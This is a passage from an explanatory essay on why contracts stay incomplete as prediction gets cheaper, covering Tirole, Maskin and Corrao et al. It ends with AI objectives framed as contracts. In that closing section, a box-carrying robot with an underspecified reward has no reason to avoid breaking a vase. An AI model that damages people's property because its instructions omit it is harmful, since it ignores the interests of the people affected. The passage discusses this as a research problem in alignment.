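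For the two firms together, more thinking is worthwhile as long as it saves more in expected corrections than it costs. The best value of b therefore satisfies

T′(b) = ρa,

where T′(b) is the cost of raising b slightly, per unit of b. The harm that an uncorrected misfit would do is absent from this rule. The firms will correct the misfit anyway, so early thinking saves them only the cost of correcting it late.

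The dairy also has a selfish reason to think ahead. Suppose a misfit would cost the dairy $150,000 if left uncorrected, and the manufacturer could correct it for $50,000. Once the contract is in force, the dairy needs the manufacturer's consent to the correction. If they split the $100,000 gain equally, the dairy pays the manufacturer $100,000, of which $50,000 is profit. The dairy will spend money to avoid handing over that $50,000, even though keeping it adds nothing to the firms' combined profit.

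A discount on the standard form partly offsets this motive, because a manufacturer that expects to make such profits can accept a lower price at the start. Tirole shows that the dairy still thinks too much whenever

(1 − ρ̂)Δ > a,

where Δ is the harm from an uncorrected misfit and ρ̂ is the probability of a misfit after a search has found nothing. The contract is then "too complete". If late correction costs nothing, all the money spent on thinking is wasted from the firms' joint point of view. If late correction costs almost as much as the misfit itself, the dairy thinks too little, because the manufacturer shares the benefit of early discovery but not its cost.

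Suppose ρ is 0.2 and thinking costs 10 × (−ln(1 − b) − b), in thousands of dollars. The firms would jointly do best if the dairy found half of all misfits, which would cost $1,930, but the dairy chooses to find about 65 per cent, which costs $4,050. The extra $2,120 saves only about $1,530 in expected corrections. More foresight is therefore not always an improvement, and some of the gaps that cheap software closes may have done little harm.

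In this model, the dairy can find any misfit if it spends enough on thinking. Certainty would cost an infinite amount, but a 99.99 per cent chance of success has a finite cost, which falls as thinking gets cheaper. In one variation, the agreement the dairy discovers may also have a fault, but further thought can reveal that fault too. As the cost of thinking approaches zero, incompleteness disappears. The model describes oversights well, but it excludes genuine novelty by assumption.

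### Adding misfits that nobody can find

A small extension, which is an illustration and not part of Tirole's paper, restores novelty to the model. Let u be the share of misfits that no amount of thinking before signing would reveal. For the rest, let thinking cost κ(−ln(1 − b) − b), so that a smaller κ means a lower cost. As Tirole requires, this cost starts at zero, rises ever more steeply, and has no upper limit.

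The firms' expected joint cost is the cost of thinking plus the cost of correcting whatever they miss:

κ(−ln(1 − b) − b) + ρa[u + (1 − u)(1 − b)].

Raising b slightly adds κb/(1 − b) to the first term and takes ρ(1 − u)a off the second, per unit of b. Call the saving m. The joint cost is lowest where the two are equal, which gives

b = m/(κ + m).

Residual incompleteness, the probability that the contract still does not fit after all worthwhile thinking, is then ρ[u + (1 − u)κ/(κ + m)]. The table uses ρ = 0.2, a = 50 and u = 0.1, with money in thousands of dollars, so m = 9.

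| Cost of thinking, κ | Findable misfits found | Spent on thinking | Residual incompleteness | Unfindable share of the residue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 47% | $1,680 | 11.5% | 17% |
| 1 | 90% | $1,400 | 3.8% | 53% |
| 0.1 | 99% | $350 | 2.2% | 91% |

The first tenfold fall in the cost of thinking removes about two-thirds of the remaining misfits. The second removes much less, because about half of the misfits left after the first cannot be found by thinking ahead. However far the cost falls, one contract in fifty will still misfit, at an expected cost of $1,000 per contract. If the dairy also thinks for selfish reasons, it will find more of the findable misfits without changing that one-in-fifty rate.

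These results depend heavily on u, whose value is unknown. With κ at 0.1, a u of 0.01 would leave a residue of 0.4 per cent, and a u of 0.5 would leave 10.2 per cent. For contracts like the insurer's, u is at most about 0.06 if 6 per cent of the insurer's next disputes will have new causes and thinking could reveal every cause already on file. That limit does not hold after a regime change or against an opponent, and u also depends on how broad the tool's record is.

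ρ and u may also change when thinking ahead becomes easier. The dairy might now sign a fifteen-year agreement for an experimental plastic, a deal it would once have considered too complicated. If that raised ρ to 0.5 and u to 0.3, residual incompleteness would be 15.2 per cent even with κ at 0.1, which is higher than for the original deal when thinking ahead was harder. The new agreement could still be the better one if it was worth enough to both firms. This is conjecture, but Tirole notes that public-private partnerships, which combine construction with years of operation, tend to have both incomplete contracts and high contracting costs. Negotiating the London Underground partnership cost £180 million, not counting what the bidders spent.

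### Gaps with other causes

Foreseeing an event doesn't help much if nobody can later prove that it happened. The dairy can require bottle walls of a certain thickness, but to enforce the term it has to measure bottles, keep samples and convince a judge. Legal scholars call the costs of enforcement back-end costs, and the costs of foreseeing contingencies, deciding what should follow and drafting the language front-end costs. Prediction tools mainly reduce front-end costs, so back-end costs may still keep contracts incomplete.

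Corrao, Flynn and Sastry (2025), in *Contractibility Design*, reach nearly the opposite conclusion. In their model, a buyer chooses what to ask of a supplier and which differences in performance the buyer will be able to prove. Suppose the manufacturer can make bottles of any strength on a continuous scale, and only the manufacturer knows what each strength costs to make. A complete contract would set a separate payment for every strength. Corrao and colleagues prove that if the buyer faces any front-end cost of telling one strength from another, however small, it should offer only a finite number of grades.

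The reason is what happens when the buyer splits a grade that is already narrow. Let t be the width of the grade.

1. The benefit of a split is roughly proportional to t³. A narrow grade contains few of the possible manufacturers, and it already suits them almost perfectly.
2. The cost is roughly proportional to t², because the contract has to distinguish each strength in the upper half from each strength in the lower half.
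3. Halving the width therefore divides the benefit by eight and the cost by only four. Below some width, another split is not worth its cost.

If the buyer has only back-end costs, the best contract has infinitely many grades. The buyer then pays for evidence only about the strength that the manufacturer delivers, and this costs the same however many grades the contract lists. Costs of proof can still change which grades the buyer wants and what it pays for them. The result also assumes that perfect proof is available at a finite price, so it does not cover facts that no court could establish.

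AEI's *Will AI Agents Make the Perfect Contract* emphasizes that even tiny front-end costs can make incomplete contracts the best choice, including in high-stakes deals. This is correct, but an incomplete contract can still have a very large, though finite, number of grades. Corrao and colleagues show that the number is at most six plus a quantity inversely proportional to the smallest front-end cost. If the limit is 36 grades today, cutting all front-end costs to a hundredth would raise it to 3,006. The reasoning about t also suggests that when these costs fall to a tenth, the best grades become about a tenth as wide and the loss from imprecision falls to about a hundredth. Contracts would never become perfectly complete, but the remaining imprecision might hardly matter. The result also does not concern novelty, because the buyer in the model knows the whole scale of strengths from the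 start.

Some imprecision is deliberate. The drafters of a contract that requires "best efforts" or "reasonable care" usually thought about effort and care and decided not to define them. Gennaioli and Ponzetto find in *Optimally Vague Contracts and the Law* that the best contract in their model contains vague clauses even if opportunistic litigants and biased judges often distort how courts apply them. Easier foresight gives the parties no reason to remove a clause they prefer to keep vague.

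Parties may also keep quiet about a danger to avoid revealing that they consider it likely, an explanation Tirole credits to the economist Kathryn Spier. Prediction tools could weaken this motive, because if every model lists floods for every factory, a manufacturer that mentions floods reveals very little about its own plant.

### When a missing description does no harm

A gap in a contract harms the parties only if they would have done better with the missing term. Maskin and Tirole (1999), in *Unforeseen Contingencies and Incomplete Contracts*, proved that parties may do just as well even if they cannot describe future events in advance. This holds if they can forecast the probabilities of their possible gains and losses and can commit not to renegotiate.

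Tirole (1999), in *Incomplete Contracts*, explains the idea with a research project. To adapt the example, suppose the dairy asks a laboratory to invent a coating that keeps milk fresh longer. A successful coating would be worth $1 million to the dairy, but nobody can describe it in advance, because the purpose of the research is to find out what it is made of. The contract has three terms.

1. When the research ends, the laboratory describes one coating.
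2. The dairy either accepts it and pays $700,000, or refuses it and pays nothing.
3. The two sides may not make any other deal.

The dairy will accept a coating worth $1 million and refuse a worthless one. The laboratory therefore earns $700,000 exactly when it succeeds, and has the same reason to work hard as it would if the contract had described the coating. Parties can extend this approach to other events by writing the contract in terms of gains and losses and adding the physical descriptions afterwards. They then need a procedure that gives each of them a reason to report truthfully what happened.

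Without the ban on other deals, the dairy could refuse a good coating, pretend that it was worthless, and then bargain to buy it separately. If the dairy and the laboratory split its value equally, the laboratory would get $500,000. Tirole shows that if the two sides are free to renegotiate, no contract in this example can promise the laboratory more than half the value.

Economists disagree about whether courts would enforce such a ban, and Tirole presents the dispute as an imaginary dialogue. The sceptic argues that a court would not block a new deal that benefits both sides, and could not easily tell it apart from other useful business between them. The defender replies that courts could build a reputation for enforcing such bans, and that they already imprison people when doing so benefits nobody once the crime has been committed.

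The theorem can still hold when the parties can renegotiate if they are risk averse, meaning they would give up some expected profit for more certainty. Maskin and Tirole add some technical conditions, which they say most of the models they know satisfy, and give examples where the conditions fail. In *On Indescribable Contingencies and Incomplete Contracts*, Maskin repeats that an inability to describe events can matter when they fail. Corrao and colleagues object on more practical grounds that a party usually cannot prove a breach of contract just by showing that it lost money, so enforcing a contract written in terms of gains and losses would still require evidence about what the other side did.

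For novel contingencies, the important condition is that the parties can forecast their payoffs. The dairy can do this without imagining shops refusing its bottles, as long as it allows for some event in which it loses $30,000 a month unless the manufacturer makes a change that costs $10,000 a month. *Unforeseen Contingencies* describes a setting in which parties can calculate their expected payoffs but cannot describe the relevant contingencies even approximately. The insurer's files might support a forecast of this kind if they recorded how much disputes cost when their cause was new.

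Such a forecast is most reliable when new troubles differ from old ones in kind but are similar in size. But an event the parties have no concept for may bring a loss or an opportunity on a scale that no earlier case suggests. Columbus could have estimated the cost of a shipwreck, but not the value of a continent he did not know existed. Besides the size of the loss, the parties would also need to forecast what each possible response would be worth to each of them.

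A regime change can make the forecast wrong even if the parties have every concept they need, because they learned their probabilities and payoffs under the old regime. A firm that had studied every month of oil futures trading from 1983 to 2019 would have found no loss caused by a negative price. If an opponent is looking for gaps, the parties also have to predict which ones the opponent will find, and the record of ordinary disputes is little help with that.

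The theorem does not apply when the parties cannot forecast their payoffs, so it does not settle whether those gaps are harmful. Tirole aims it at economists' models of incomplete contracts, which assume the parties know enough about their payoffs to make rational investments. He does not claim that real contracts are efficient, and he sympathizes with both sides of the debate. Models of genuine unawareness might describe the harder cases better, but Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini (1998), in *Recent developments in modeling unforeseen contingencies*, saw hurdles to using them in contract theory.

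### Coping without a list

Suppose the shops refuse the dairy's bottles in the second year of the agreement, for a reason nobody foresaw. The parties can prepare for such an event without naming it, by agreeing in advance how they will decide what to do.

One way is to write a broad standard. If the agreement calls for "bottles suitable for selling fresh milk" instead of naming the plastic, the dairy has a good argument that bottles no shop will accept do not qualify. Public bodies often work under such standards. Tirole gives the example of the US Department of State, whose stated objective included "promoting the long-range security and well-being of the United States". With a standard this broad, though, the manufacturer could reply that the bottles hold milk well, and neither firm would know what a court would decide.

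Thomas (2023), in *Rational Contract Design*, sets out the traditional view that parties choose between vague standards and precise rules by weighing front-end costs against back-end costs. Easier prediction makes precise rules more attractive for familiar events because it lowers the cost of writing them. It could also make standards more attractive if software can predict how a court will apply them. The dairy cannot write a precise rule for a genuinely novel event, so it can only choose between a standard and some other way of deciding later.

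Standards also help future drafters. According to Gennaioli and Ponzetto, lawsuits over vague clauses produce precedents that make later contracts more complete. The firms in the first lawsuit pay for a ruling that others can use. If prediction tools led parties to replace standards with detailed rules, courts might issue fewer such rulings, and drafters and software would have less to learn from.

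Another way is to give one party the right to decide whatever the contract leaves open. Economists call this a residual control right, and ownership is the main example. An owner may use an asset in any way that does not conflict with a contract, custom or law. If the dairy owned the bottle plant, it could switch to a different plastic without asking anyone. This works even for events that nobody could have described, because the contract only has to specify who decides.

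But giving one side control can weaken the other side's incentives. If the laboratory owns whatever it invents, it can bargain for $500,000 when it succeeds, whereas if the dairy owns the invention, the laboratory gets nothing extra and has no reason to do more than the minimum. The party with control can also use it selfishly, so the dairy's right to change the shape of the bottle at sixty days' notice should probably not extend to the price.

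In Tirole's model, where thinking through a contract takes effort, a buyer that owns the seller's technology doesn't have to look for misfits in advance, because it can correct them alone. He cites evidence that local governments tend to provide a service themselves when contracting for it would be complex. Short contracts also reduce the thinking required, since the parties can wait until they know more. Easier prediction should therefore make long contracts between separate firms more attractive when the risks are familiar. Firms have less reason to give up control rights or short terms when they expect surprises of an unknown kind, even if prediction is easier.

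The parties can also do nothing in advance and renegotiate when the shops complain. By then they know what has happened, but the dairy may have to pay the manufacturer far more than the change costs. Renegotiation fails if the event has bankrupted either firm. It works best when both firms care about their reputations. Tirole cites a 1963 study by the law professor Stewart Macaulay, in which a businessman said that nobody who hopes for further business reads "legalistic contract clauses" to the other side. In Tirole's model, the dairy has no reason to think ahead if the manufacturer always honours the spirit of the agreement and corrections are free.

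If renegotiation fails, a court can fill the gap. The judge's task is easier than the drafters' because she knows which event occurred, while they had to think of it among millions of possibilities. But she may decide years later, and she may not understand the trade as well as the parties do. A language model could answer within seconds, and the parties could agree in advance to accept its answer. But models are much better at recovering usual terms than unusual ones, and an unprecedented event has no usual term. The parties would also have to agree on which facts to give the model, and they may be quarrelling about those facts.

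These methods replace a prediction about events with a judgment about people or institutions. The dairy has to trust the courts if it relies on a standard, the holder of the right if it relies on a control right, and the manufacturer if it relies on renegotiation. It can often judge whether to trust them from past cases, even when those cases don't help it predict the event. The dairy may have no idea why shops will refuse its bottles but still know from experience that the manufacturer behaves decently in a crisis.

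### Norms as implied terms for AI systems

People who write objectives for AI systems have fewer of these methods available. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, who compare reward functions to contracts, discuss a robot whose reward depends only on carrying boxes across a room. If somebody puts a vase in its path, the robot gets no extra reward for going around it. A human worker whose contract mentions only boxes would avoid the vase, because she knows that her employer and other people would disapprove of her breaking it and that doing so would have legal consequences. They conclude that designers need to build systems that can also use outside norms to fill gaps in their instructions, by predicting which actions a human community would consider wrong and penalizing those actions.

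*Societal Frameworks Can Improve LLM Alignment* (Stanczak, Meade, Hadfield and colleagues, 2025) applies this idea to language models. Developers often train these models on people's choices between pairs of answers, which cover only a few of the situations a model will meet. A model that has learned to be helpful may still recommend a bar to somebody in a place where alcohol is forbidden. Stanczak and colleagues want models to learn such local norms, as well as the economic and legal arrangements that people use when their agreements have gaps. They also propose that the people affected help decide what a model's unclear objectives mean. The paper argues for a direction of research and deliberately leaves out the technical details, so it is not evidence that the approach works.

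Norms can cover a novel case the way a broad standard does. Nobody needs to foresee the robot breaking the vase if the system has learned that people dislike having their belongings broken. But a system also learns norms from a record of past cases, and it may apply them badly in a situation unlike any in that record. Some new situations have no settled norm, as when people have not yet decided whether a newly discovered compound in plastic is acceptable. In these cases, a system that predicts human judgments perfectly will predict only that people disagree.

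### Agents whose awareness grows

Software can also learn about unforeseen situations by encountering them. *When a Reinforcement Learning Agent Encounters Unknown Unknowns* (Zhu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) studies an agent that begins with an incomplete list of the states its environment can be in. The agent keeps an estimate of the reward it can expect from each state on the list, so when it arrives in a state that is not on the list, it has no estimate for it.

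1. It chooses the action with the highest average estimate across the states it already knows.
2. After the episode ends, it adds the new state to its list and gives it the average value of the known states.
3. It revises this value in later episodes as it learns what the state is really like.

Zhu and colleagues measure success by regret, the total reward the agent loses compared with an agent that knew every state and the best action in each. With S states, A actions, H steps in an episode and T episodes, they prove that, with high probability and leaving aside logarithmic factors, the regret is at most of the order of

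√(H³SAT) + H⁴SA + H²S√T.

The last term is added to the bound for the original method, which starts with a complete list of states. Because the regret grows with the square root of T, the average loss per episode shrinks towards zero. In this sense, the agent can recover from starting with an incomplete list.

The theorem depends on assumptions that few contracts would satisfy. It assumes that the number of states is finite and that every action in every state has some minimum chance of leading to any other state. For a million episodes of ten steps each, with a 5 per cent chance that the guarantee fails, that minimum is about one in 2,400, so the agent will very probably meet any given state within its first thousand episodes. The theorem also assumes that the environment follows the same rules in every episode, which rules out a regime change.

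Zhu and colleagues also assume a "homeland condition", under which an unknown state is, with high probability, no more valuable than the average known one. Their algorithm needs to start with optimistic values, and this condition makes the average a safe upper estimate. But the average can underestimate danger, so if an unknown state would destroy the bottle plant, the agent has no reason to avoid it before the first visit.

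The agent returns to a familiar starting state after each episode, so it can recover from a bad first visit to a new state. This setup suits a system that learns in a simulator or makes many small, reversible decisions. But the dairy has one agreement that runs for three years, and if an unforeseen event closes its plant in the second winter, it cannot go back to the day of signing and try again.
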